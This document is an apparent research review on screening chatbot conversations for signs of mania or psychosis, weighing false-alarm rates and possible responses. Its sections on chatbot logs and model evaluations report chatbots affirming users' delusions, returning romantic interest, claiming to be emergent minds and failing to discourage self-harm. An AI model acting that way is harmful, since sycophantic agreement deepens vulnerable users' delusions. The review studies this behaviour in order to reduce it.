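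Other researchers have tried to predict who will become ill rather than when. Dalal, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical psychopathology-based early relapse prediction model using speech and language in psychosis*, recorded 68 people in a first episode of psychosis as they described pictures for three minutes. Twelve relapsed within a year. A model based on speech and a rating from a clinical interview predicted these relapses better than one based on sex, education, cannabis use and everyday functioning. People who spoke in simpler clauses were more likely to relapse. The researchers left coherence out of the model because, in these patients, it was related to saying little rather than to disorganised speech. They recorded each person only once, so the study can't show how anyone's speech changed over time.

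*Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing*, a 2026 review, covers three studies that used interviews to predict which people at high risk would develop psychosis. Two were 79% and 90% accurate. In the more accurate one, by Rezaii and colleagues, the predictors were speech with little content and words about voices and sounds, which fits the rise in words about hearing on Facebook. These participants were already known to be at risk, and an interviewer had asked them about unusual experiences, neither of which is true of most chatbot users.

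Newer language models can read such interviews directly. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (2026) tested 11 of them on 678 partial transcripts. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the best, recognised 93% of the high-risk cases but also labelled 42% of the others as high-risk. Most errors came from treating ordinary experiences as symptoms. This would be a much bigger problem among chatbot users, because few of them are developing psychosis.

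### Mania in text

Many of the best-known language signs of mania are in the voice. *Acoustic and Natural Language Markers for Bipolar Disorder* links mania to pressured speech and depression to longer pauses. Typed messages don't capture pauses or speaking rate, but a company could count words and look for grandiose content.

Research on language models and mania is at an early stage. Zaher, Ahrens and colleagues found 43 relevant studies of speech and mood in bipolar disorder published up to February 2026 (*Speech and Language Markers of Bipolar Disorder*, 2026). Tremopoulos, De Prisco and colleagues, whose own dataset had 41 recordings, note that few researchers have systematically tested language models on real interviews with bipolar patients (*A pipeline for automatic bipolar disorder analysis through anonymization and LLM-as-a-judge*, 2026).

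Some studies have linked bipolar disorder to a narrower vocabulary, less coherence and more use of "I", according to *Machine Learning Classification of Bipolar Disorder Across Mood States*. But differences between people with and without a diagnosis don't show how one person's writing changes when mania begins. None of this research tests whether a change in someone's typed messages is an early sign of mania.

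### Chatbot logs from people with delusions

Moore and colleagues studied 19 chat logs shared by users or their family members. These logs most closely resemble the data a detector would use. About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories about topics such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was conscious. Three felt that someone was watching them.

The model agreed with the human majority with a kappa of 0.566, compared with 0.613 among the humans, but its reliability varied by topic. Two researchers checked every message it had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 labels for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts.

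The study can show what happened in these conversations and in what order. For example, once a user had expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Because there was no comparison group, we can't tell which features set these users apart. All 19 wrote at some point as if the chatbot were sentient, but that would be useless as a warning sign if many healthy users do the same.

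Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same logs to study how users and chatbots influence each other. The language model labelled 15.3% of user messages as delusional, with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.80. If those rates held across all the logs, it wrongly labelled about 6% of the messages that were not delusional. At that rate, a user with no delusions who sent 200 messages in a week would get about 12 false labels. The number would probably be lower for someone asking about recipes and higher for a novelist.

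In the statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades over time. The table gives each effect's initial strength in log-odds (0 means no effect) and its half-life in turns. A turn is one message from whichever party the effect acts on.

| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
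| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

The user's effect on the chatbot is strong but fades almost completely within a few turns. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages lasts longest, with about a quarter remaining after five turns. This suggests that users often introduced a delusional idea and chatbots kept it going. The statistical model fitted the logs clearly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user.

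This is still weaker evidence than an experiment would give. The test checks whether the chatbot's messages help predict the user's next ones, which they could do without causing them. For instance, if a user is sleeping less each night and becoming more ill, both sides of the conversation may become more delusional. The labelling could also produce part of the pattern, because the language model that labelled each message was given the previous three as context. A delusional reply from the chatbot may have made that model more likely to label the user's next message as delusional too. Because every log came from someone with delusions, the study also can't show how often people talk to an equally agreeable chatbot and come to no harm.

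Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, included a comparison group, but their users were simulated. A language model imitated Reddit users, based on five of each person's posts, in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 and two smaller models. One group was based on people who posted often in forums on topics such as paranoia and hearing voices, and the other on people who posted about subjects such as cooking or physics. A measure called DelusionScore rose over the conversation in the first group and stayed level or fell in the second.

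DelusionScore is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text belongs with posts from the first set of forums. Some of those forums were about depersonalisation and excessive daydreaming, which are not psychosis. When two people labelled 100 of the posts by hand, their labels matched the forum-based ones only 80% of the time. The score may therefore partly measure emotional or introspective writing. In the study, two language models drifted toward this kind of language together when one imitated a troubled person, and the researchers say they make no clinical claims.

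### What can look like drift

Fiction and role-play are the most obvious sources of false drift. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the model distinguish role-play from sincere statements, but it still made mistakes. Mehta and colleagues excluded fiction, jokes and hypothetical statements from their definition of a delusion, but the model still had to identify them.

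Ignoring anything that looks like fiction could mean missing delusions. One of the 19 users engaged in sexual role-play with a chatbot and came to treat it as conscious. Another wrote at length in the voice of a prophet and tried to found a church. In those logs, the role-play and religious writing were closely tied to the delusions. Someone with long-held religious beliefs may write just as much about God or angels, so it matters whether the subject is new for that person and whether it is changing how they live. A chat log may show whether the subject is new, but often won't show how the person's life is changing.

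The remaining sources of false drift are inferred from how the measures work. Switching from English to Spanish would change nearly every English word count at once. People writing in their second language also often use shorter sentences and simpler clauses. Dalal and colleagues linked simpler clauses to relapse, and Nguyen and colleagues found that patients' posts were easier to read than those of healthy volunteers. A bilingual user who began writing more in their weaker language could therefore resemble someone becoming ill. Moore and colleagues left out logs in languages other than English, so their results can't show whether this happens.

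Pasted text causes a similar problem. A law student who pastes in witness statements from a murder trial will seem preoccupied with death, and lyrics or computer code can have very low coherence. A company could record when a user pastes something and try to set that text aside, but some pasted text is itself a warning sign. One of the 19 users pasted the same ritual message into many conversations to preserve the chatbot's "personality".

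Users may also pick up the chatbot's style. If a chatbot keeps calling an idea a breakthrough, a user may start using the word without becoming more convinced of the idea. A chatbot's edits could also hide signs of illness. Someone whose thoughts are disorganised might ask the chatbot to tidy up their notes and then paste the result into the next message, which would make their writing look more coherent just as they were becoming more ill.

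### Whether drift adds anything to content

A user's statement that a song contains a secret message for them is much stronger evidence than a fall in coherence. A company that already scores the content of messages may gain little from also counting pronouns. Even for depression, a model based on the words in people's ChatGPT histories had an AUROC of only 0.591.

Drift could still help in three situations. One is telling a new belief from an old one. A language model might give the same score to messages from a user who has written about spirits every week for two years and from one who began on Monday, although the two cases are different. To tell them apart, the company would track how often each user's messages match a code, rather than their word categories or coherence. At the error rate estimated above, one match is very weak evidence, but labelling errors alone would be unlikely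 to explain a rise from 6% of messages to 25% within a fortnight.

Hypomania does not involve delusions. Someone entering a hypomanic episode might send more messages and start several ambitious projects, none of them alarming on its own. Only a comparison with their usual behaviour could reveal the change. Hypomania therefore seems the best argument for measuring drift, but it also has the least evidence from patients' own text.

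Some users hide what they believe, perhaps because they suspect the company is watching. Their wording might change even if they never mention the belief. But they may also write less or stop using the chatbot, leaving too little text to measure.

It is also unclear whether drift would give an earlier warning than content. The changes on Facebook appeared in the month before a hospital stay, and symptoms may already have been present for much of that time. To find out, researchers would need chat logs from people whose episodes a clinician had dated and from similar people who stayed well. They could then test whether a model using both drift and content detected episodes earlier, or with fewer false alarms, than one using content alone.

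## Setting a threshold when few users are ill

Very few chatbot users are manic or psychotic in any given week, so most flags will be false alarms unless the detector is almost never wrong about people who are well. At the accuracy reported in the psychosis studies, about 1 flag in 220 would be correct. Whether a company could accept that depends on what happens after a flag. Making the chatbot slightly more cautious requires much less certainty than locking someone's account.

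### Why rarity matters so much

Suppose a company screens *n* users, and a share *p* of them are ill. A detector with sensitivity *Se* flags *n* × *p* × *Se* of the people who are ill. If its specificity is *Sp*, it also flags *n* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) of the people who are not. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the positive predictive value (PPV), and *n* cancels out:

PPV = (*Se* × *p*) / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*))

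The effect of rarity is easier to see in odds:

correct flags / false flags = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *Se* / (1 − *Sp*)

The first fraction depends only on the users and the second only on the detector. A flag from a detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity multiplies the odds that a user is ill by 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2). If 7 people in 10,000 are ill, the odds rise from 7:9,993 to 28:9,993, a predictive value of 0.3%. The predictive value was 31% in the earlier example, where 1 person in 10 was ill.

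Specificity affects these odds much more than sensitivity does. If the detector caught every case, it would multiply the odds by 5 rather than 4. If its specificity rose to 99% instead, it would multiply them by 80.

### How many users show signs of psychosis or mania

The figure of 7 in 10,000 comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that around 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, and 0.07% of that is about 560,000 people a week.

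The estimate is based on signs that OpenAI's system detected in conversations, not on diagnoses. It may include some people who were writing fiction, and it leaves out anyone who was psychotic but showed no sign of it in their chats. In a footnote, OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The post does not give the system's precision or recall.

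A tiny error rate can greatly distort an estimate this small. Suppose 0.03% of users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that found all of them, but also wrongly flagged 0.04% of everyone else, would flag 0.07% of users, more than twice the true figure. OpenAI warns that its numbers may change materially as its methods improve. Raicu quotes a warning from Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at the company, that AI companies tend to publish information that makes them seem to have the problem under control.

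OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, but neither it nor OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says how many show signs of psychosis or mania.

The 0.07% presumably includes people who have been ill for months. New cases are much rarer. If 15 to 100 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year, only 3 to 19 in a million users would develop it in a given week. A detector meant to catch first episodes as they begin would therefore have an even lower predictive value than those calculated below.

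### One million users

In a million users, 0.07% is 700 people. For this example, assume that all 700 are ill and that no one else is. Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.88. This is optimistic, because the two figures come from different models of psychotic relapse and neither model achieved both.

The detector would flag 539 of the 700 cases and about 119,900 other people, so its positive predictive value would be 0.45%. The table shows results at higher specificities. The figures in the third and fourth columns hold only if sensitivity stays at 0.77.

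| Specificity | Others flagged | Cases flagged, fixed sensitivity | PPV | Cases flagged, stricter threshold | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 119,900 | 539 | 0.45% | 539 | 0.45% |
| 99% | 9,990 | 539 | 5% | 238 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 539 | 35% | 84 | 8% |

The last two columns are more realistic for a company that only raises its threshold, because they account for the extra cases a stricter threshold misses. They assume that risk scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for cases and one for everyone else. Under that assumption, the detector has an AUROC of about 0.91, higher than that of any relapse model in the review by Ghelfi and colleagues. But at a specificity of 99.9%, it would still miss 616 of the 700 cases. The company would need a better detector to reach a predictive value of 35% without missing so many.

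Systems that read what people write can reach a specificity of about 99%, at least for suicide and self-harm. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (*Beyond Simulations*, 2026) audited conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by a company that employs several of them. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the system had flagged, and found suicidal or self-harm content in six. A language model had flagged all six and five of the other 594, giving a specificity of 99.2% and a predictive value of 55%. If cases were as rare as in OpenAI's estimate, the same error rates would give a predictive value of about 8%. Because there were only six cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The researchers have not validated the method for mania or delusions.

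Specificity can fall sharply on new data. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a crisis filter made by Verily, the health company where most of them work. Its specificity was 99.2% on the company's own simulated messages, which included 100 about psychosis, but 85.9% on messages about suicide and self-harm from an outside dataset. At a base rate of 0.07%, that drop would cut the predictive value from about 8% to 0.5%.

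A filter with a high predictive value can also miss many cases. On Verily's simulated messages, OpenAI's moderation filter wrongly flagged only one of 900 ordinary messages but missed 523 of 900 crisis messages, while Verily's filter missed nine. Nelson and colleagues calculate that if 2% of messages involved a crisis, about 90% of the OpenAI filter's flags would be correct, compared with 72% for Verily's. The researchers concluded that even the best filters raise too many false alarms to work without human oversight.

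### People who have disclosed a bipolar diagnosis

A company would get much better results by screening only people who have said they have bipolar disorder and have opted in, because many more of them would be ill. *Bipolar depression* (Baldessarini, Vázquez and Tondo, 2020) reports figures from a review of 15 studies, in which patients in treatment were ill 43.6% of the time on average and depressed 31.8% of the time. That leaves about 12% of the time in mania, hypomania or a mixed state, so about 1,200 of every 10,000 such users would be in one of these states in a given week.

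With the same sensitivity of 0.77 and specificity of 0.88, the detector would flag 924 of those 1,200 people and 1,056 of the others, so 47% of the people it flagged would be true cases. If the specificity were 0.99 and the sensitivity stayed the same, that share would be 91%. The 47% is close to the 46% that Lipschitz and colleagues found with Fitbits.

This calculation applies to people who are already manic. For warnings before an episode, the base rate is the share of people about to start one. Tokumitsu, Yasui-Furukori and colleagues (2021), in *Real-world clinical predictors of manic/hypomanic episodes among outpatients with bipolar disorder*, followed 2,231 outpatients in Japan through their medical records. Over a year, 694 of them (31%, although the paper gives 29.1%) had a manic or hypomanic episode. That is roughly 0.7% of patients a week, or 70 in 10,000. The detector would flag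 54 of those 70 and about 1,190 other people, so only 4% of its warnings would be correct.

Even 0.7% a week may be too high for people who are well. Of the 694 patients, 243 were already in a manic or mixed state when the year began, so some of their episodes may have been continuations of that state. Of the 942 who started the year in remission, 183 had an episode, which is about 0.4% a week.

An opt-in system would also miss people who have never had a diagnosis, including many of those in a first psychotic episode.

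### Screening the same people every week

A weekly detector checks each user 52 times a year. If its errors are independent from week to week, the chance of falsely flagging someone who stays well at least once in a year is 1 − *Sp*⁵², where *Sp* is the specificity of a single weekly check.

| Specificity each week | Chance of a false flag within a year | Average false flags per person per year |
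|---|---|---|
| 88% | 99.9% | 6.2 |
| 99% | 41% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 5% | 0.05 |

Cancer screening has the same problem, but the tests are much further apart. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* estimates that about 18% of people who are healthy at 50 will have a false positive by 74 if they take a test with a specificity of 98% every two years. With a specificity of 95%, the figure is about 40%. People take about a dozen tests over those 24 years, and a weekly detector would run as many in three months.

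In practice, some people get false positives more often than others. According to *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, 45% of women with a history of a breast lump would have at least one false positive over ten mammograms, compared with 17% of other women. Among chatbot users, a nurse who works nights and writes horror stories might set off the detector repeatedly. In the most extreme case, a detector with a specificity of 99% would wrongly flag the same 1% of users every week. Each of them would get 52 false flags in a year, and the share of users with any false flag would be 1% instead of the 41% expected if errors were independent.

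A company could raise the threshold for people it has wrongly flagged before. But if one of them later became manic, the detector would be less likely to flag the episode.

### Combining signals

Requiring two signals to agree can remove most false alarms, but only if the signals tend to be wrong about different people. Suppose a timing signal wrongly flags 5% of users who are well and a content signal wrongly flags 1%. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only 0.05% of well users. If each catches 77% of cases independently, both will flag 59% of cases. Among a million users, the combined detector would flag 415 cases and about 500 other people, a predictive value of 45%.

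The two signals' errors are unlikely to be independent, because a single event can affect both. For example, a novelist with a deadline may write all night about a character who hears voices. If 20% of the content signal's false alarms also had unusual timing, instead of 5%, the predictive value would fall to 17%. If all of them did, the predictive value would be 4%, slightly worse than the 5% from the content signal alone, because requiring both signals also misses more cases.

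Running the same model several times helps even less than one might expect. Stamatis and colleagues ran their language model four times on each conversation and, in the final version, counted a flag only if at least three runs agreed. This method still wrongly flagged 5 of the 594 conversations without suicidal or self-harm content. If the runs had been independent, each would have needed a false-alarm rate of about 13% to produce that many, and at least one run would have flagged more than 40% of all conversations. In the September batch, for which the researchers reported this figure, only about 6% of conversations were flagged by at least one run, so the runs were mostly making the same mistakes.

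### Weighing a missed case against a false flag

Doctors face a similar choice when they decide how likely an illness must be before they act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. At 20%, the odds of cancer are 1 to 4, so he treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* uses the same reasoning to explain that someone with a threshold of 5% considers a missed case 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

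Once a company has chosen the lowest probability at which it would act, *p*ₜ, it can compare thresholds using a measure called net benefit, which *Extensions to decision curve analysis* defines as:

net benefit = correct flags / *n* − (false flags / *n*) × *p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)

The last fraction is the harm of one false flag divided by the harm of one missed case. The table below applies the formula to the million users, with the more realistic case numbers from the stricter thresholds. Each score is in cases per million users, so 138 is as good as catching 138 cases with no false flags, and flagging nobody scores 0.

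| One missed case is as bad as | Specificity 88% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 false flags | 419 | 228 | 83 |
| 100 false flags | −660 | 138 | 74 |
| 5 false flags | −23,444 | −1,761 | −116 |

The first row might suit a very mild response, such as making the chatbot a little less enthusiastic about grand plans. Most users would hardly notice the change, so the loosest threshold does best even though fewer than 1 in 200 flags is correct. The last row might suit a severe response, such as suspending an account or contacting a relative. At all three thresholds, a response this severe would do more harm than flagging nobody. A company could therefore set several thresholds, with stronger responses at stricter thresholds.

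In this calculation, the harm of a missed case is only the harm that the response would have prevented. If a less enthusiastic chatbot makes no difference to someone who is manic, missing them does no extra harm, and no false flags are justified. Nobody has measured how much any of these responses helps, so the ratios in the table are only illustrative.

Different responses can need different thresholds, as they do in suicide prevention. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic study of US primary care that assumed a specificity of 95%. A safety plan and phone calls would be cost-effective if at least 0.8% of the people flagged went on to attempt suicide, while cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, would need at least 1.7%. These percentages are low partly because a suicide attempt is so serious, and they don't carry over to mania or to a chatbot's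 replies.

If a health service saves an expensive response for the people a model ranks at highest risk of suicide, most suicide attempts may still be among everyone else. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* found that specificity was generally above 90%, but sensitivity was below 50% and predictive values were very low. In one study that the review cites, the 5% of mental health patients with the highest scores accounted for 43% of suicide attempts over the next 90 days.

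Staffing can also limit how low the threshold is set. According to *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, health systems consider their capacity as well as a model's accuracy when they choose a cut-off. Stamatis and colleagues at first sent clinicians any conversation that at least one of the four runs had flagged and the chatbot's separate safety classifier had missed. They raised the requirement to three runs because the clinicians could not keep up with the false alarms.

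ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, so a detector with 99% specificity would produce more than 9 million flags a week. If one person could review 250 flags a week, OpenAI would need about 37,000 reviewers.

### Whether false alarms help people who are unwell in other ways

Some false alarms may still be useful. A person the detector wrongly flags as manic might be depressed, suicidal or short of sleep, and might benefit if the chatbot asked how they were. The opted-in bipolar users spend about 32% of their time depressed, so even if the errors were random, about 380 of the 1,056 false flags would involve someone who was depressed that week. Some of the false alarms in the Facebook study by Birnbaum and colleagues also coincided with psychotic symptoms.

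The argument is much weaker for the general public. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in a million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the 119,900 false alarms fell at random, they would include about 180 of these people. Even if the detector flagged all 1,500, they would make up only 1.3% of its false alarms. A system that looked directly for suicidal statements would find them while disturbing other users far less.

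Depressive symptoms, by contrast, are common enough that many false flags would fall on people who have them. About a quarter of the ChatGPT users surveyed by Sehgal and colleagues had at least moderate symptoms. If all users were like them, about 30,000 of the 119,900 false flags would fall on someone with such symptoms. But messaging users at random would reach the same share of people with symptoms. The detector improves on this only if the people it wrongly flags are unwell more often than other users. Even the model that Sehgal and colleagues built to detect depressive symptoms raised the share only from about 25% to 34%. If a mania detector's false flags happened to do as well, they would reach about 10,000 more people with depressive symptoms than random messages would, but two-thirds of them would still fall on people without such symptoms.

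False alarms can also do harm. *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result* cites evidence from medical screening that false positives cause stress, strain relationships and make people less likely to attend later screenings. If a chatbot wrongly tells a user that they seem manic, the user might ignore the same message later when it is true. A general question about sleep carries less of this risk, and could be useful to someone who is depressed or exhausted. But advice to slow down and put off new projects could be unhelpful for a depressed person who is already struggling to get out of bed.

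## Choosing what the chatbot does after a flag

Having the chatbot stop agreeing with delusional claims is one of the mildest responses a company could choose, and the one researchers have tested most thoroughly. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic do this much more reliably than GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the reported cases. The tests measure only what chatbots write, so they can't show whether a better reply helps someone who is manic or psychotic. There is little evidence on stronger responses.

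The table lists the options roughly from mild to severe. The last two columns are inference.

| Response | Cost to a wrongly flagged user | Would the user know? |
|---|---|---|
| Less agreement with ungrounded claims | Unwanted reality checks, perhaps on the plot of a novel | Probably not |
| Break reminder | A short interruption | Yes |
| Question about sleep | Irritation, or a feeling of being watched | Yes, but not why the chatbot asked |
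| Switch to a safer model | A change of style, perhaps worse answers | Only if the company tells them |
| Limits on memory or session length | Lost continuity, interrupted work | Yes for session limits, perhaps not for memory |
| Offer of help | A hint that they are ill | Yes |
| Message to a chosen contact | Embarrassment, or a strained relationship | Probably, once the contact gets in touch |
| Human review | A stranger reads private conversations | Probably not |
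| Emergency services | Police or an ambulance at the door | Yes |

### Agreeing less with delusional claims

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians, to change how it answers people who may be psychotic or manic. It had also updated its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, to say that they should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress. These changes apply to everyone who uses the default model, whether or not they have been flagged.

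OpenAI gives the example of a user who writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The reply acknowledges the fear and says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It offers calming exercises, such as naming five things the user can see, and suggests talking to a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. It ends with "Let's keep talking" and a question about what feels most frightening. This might comfort someone who is scared and alone, but it could also keep a person who badly needs sleep at the screen.

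OpenAI's own tests show a large improvement, but they overstate how much ChatGPT improved in general. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an automated grader scored the new model as 92% compliant with the company's guidelines, compared with 27% for the August version of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the test around cases its existing models were handling badly, so the old model was bound to score poorly.

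Clinicians' ratings showed a smaller improvement than the automated scores. Clinicians reviewed 677 replies to difficult conversations and found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o. The automated scores imply that undesired replies fell by about 90%, from 73% to 8%, but that comparison is with a different older model. Clinicians rating replies in these and other sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

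Outside researchers have found wide differences between chatbots. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with five kinds of psychological vulnerability, including psychosis and mania. The simulated user had up to ten turns to try to get a harmful reply from each of nine chatbots. Another model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

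Across 810 conversations, the chatbots did worst with simulated psychotic and manic users, and their replies to those users also deteriorated fastest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score (1.02, where lower is better), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the worst. Claude models simulated the users and scored the replies, but Sonnet 4.5 still scored best when GPT-5 did these tasks instead. The automated scores correlated only moderately with those of 27 clinicians (0.49), although the clinicians' scores correlated even less with one another (0.41).

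Weilnhammer and colleagues also tried correcting a conversation partway through. They replaced the chatbot's first reply that scored 7 or more with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies were safer by only about 0.4 points on average. A single correction is unlikely to make up for a chatbot that agrees too readily.

Real delusional conversations often last much longer than ten turns. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher played Lee, a depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation, while GPT-5 Instant encouraged him. Five models then answered the same worrying messages, preceded by none, 50 or all 116 turns of that conversation. In one message, Lee said he planned to stop his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the risk in each reply from 0 to 3.

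Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o averaged risk scores between 1.5 and 1.9, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant averaged below 0.3. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history. The two safer models did more to protect Lee as the history grew, for example by challenging his beliefs or directing him to help.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used 589 excerpts from real conversations, each up to 20 messages long, taken from 18 of the 19 logs in Moore's earlier study. At each user message, the model being tested received the excerpt up to that point and wrote the next reply, which another language model judged. The table shows how often some of the models behaved in ways linked to delusions or helped users towards harm.

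| Model | Delusion-linked behaviour | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Under 1% |

The fairest comparison for GPT-5.4 is with GPT-4o's second test, because the researchers deliberately chose excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, and almost any model would look better than those original replies. Compared with GPT-4o's second test, GPT-5.4 still showed over two-thirds less delusion-linked behaviour. But newer or larger models were not better at everything. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relational behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%).

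The two studies found opposite effects of a long history on safer models. Nicholls and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 became more protective, but Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 got worse. Each extra 100 messages added about 4 percentage points to its delusion-linked behaviour. When Moore and colleagues added 350 messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in suicidal users rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

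This may be because Lee's story builds steadily towards an obvious crisis, while real logs are messier. Nicholls and colleagues also collected only one reply for each combination of model, history and message. The real logs are probably the better guide to everyday use, although a language model judged the replies to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests, so the rankings may be out of date.

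### Break reminders and questions about sleep

ChatGPT suggests taking a break during long sessions. According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation republished by MIT Media Lab, the idea came from a study of heavy users published in March 2025. Some OpenAI employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous. The company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

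OpenAI does not appear to have published evidence that the reminders make people stop. Someone with racing thoughts can dismiss one in a second. But an unneeded reminder is such a minor interruption that a company can show one to everybody after a very long session, without estimating who might be ill.

Asking about sleep could do more, because the answer can help distinguish mania from ordinary sleep loss. A nurse on night shifts or a parent with a new baby can easily explain the late messages. Someone who replies that they have slept two hours a night since Sunday and feel wonderful has described a central symptom of mania, since people who are merely short of sleep usually feel tired. In that case, the chatbot could suggest rest and advise against big decisions for a few days.

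No study appears to have tested having a chatbot ask users about their sleep after a flag. Some manic users will say they slept well, or object to the question. The chatbot could at least explain why it is asking, for example by mentioning that the user has been writing since midnight.

### Switching to a safer model

OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes what the company calls a real-time router, which it uses for sensitive conversations. If a conversation becomes sensitive, the router can move it from the model it started on to a safer one.

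The tests by Nicholls and colleagues and by Moore and colleagues resemble such a switch, because in both a model had to continue a conversation that another model had begun. The results suggest that a switch can work without deleting the history. The safer models often took responsibility for the earlier replies as if they had written them, so that Lee would not feel betrayed by the change of direction.

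The benefit of switching models depends on which model takes over. When given the full conversation history, GPT-4o adopted the earlier chatbot's name and personality and told Lee that it was an emergent mind. Switching adds nothing if a company's default model is already its safest. Otherwise, the company could make the safer model the default for everyone, which would also protect at-risk people the router misses.

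### Limiting memory or session length

Shorter conversations would probably be safer. In the logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did the most to sustain delusional content. A new chat with no memory of the old one would have no earlier replies to stay consistent with. Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, recommends encouraging users to start new chats more often. According to the news report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, OpenAI says that it already does this and that its safeguards work less well in long conversations.

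But a new chat also leaves out the earlier warning signs. A question about how much notice to give before quitting a job looks ordinary without the chat in which the user spent the previous night planning to save the world. A strict time limit would interrupt people who are working, and might cut off someone in distress who has nobody else to talk to.

In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", which are short factual notes that carry earlier signs of risk over from one chat to the next. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time if a serious safety concern comes up. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not mania or psychosis.

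In tests with risk spread across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether these are percentage points. If half the replies were safe before, a 39% improvement could mean that about 70% were safe afterward, or that 89% were. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained errors.

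A company could write similar notes about mania, recording, for instance, that a user had mentioned sleeping two hours a night and selling their house. The notes would need careful wording. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) had weaker chatbots summarise the conversation before each reply. The chatbots were then less likely to direct simulated users to help. They also seemed to confirm delusions more, perhaps because the summaries repeated the delusional ideas.

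### Offering help or alerting a contact

ChatGPT shows local crisis lines and encourages people in distress to contact a professional or someone they trust, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. There seems to be no published evidence on how many manic or psychotic users act on these suggestions. Many may refuse, because people tend to lose insight into their illness as an episode worsens. Help with a practical problem, such as getting to sleep, might be easier to accept than a suggestion that they are ill.

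People close to the user may notice more. In the Human Line Project's reports, relatives, friends and others mentioned mania more than twice as often as users did. Parents can already receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT. In February 2026, OpenAI said adults would soon be able to choose a trusted contact for it to notify if the user might need support. By May, it said ChatGPT connects people with someone they trust when needed. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often these alerts are right.

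A contact who knows the user well might quickly tell a manic episode from a busy week. But the user might suspect that contact of plotting against them, and might take an alert as proof. And if the company screened all its users, nearly all of its alerts would be false alarms.

### Human review and emergency services

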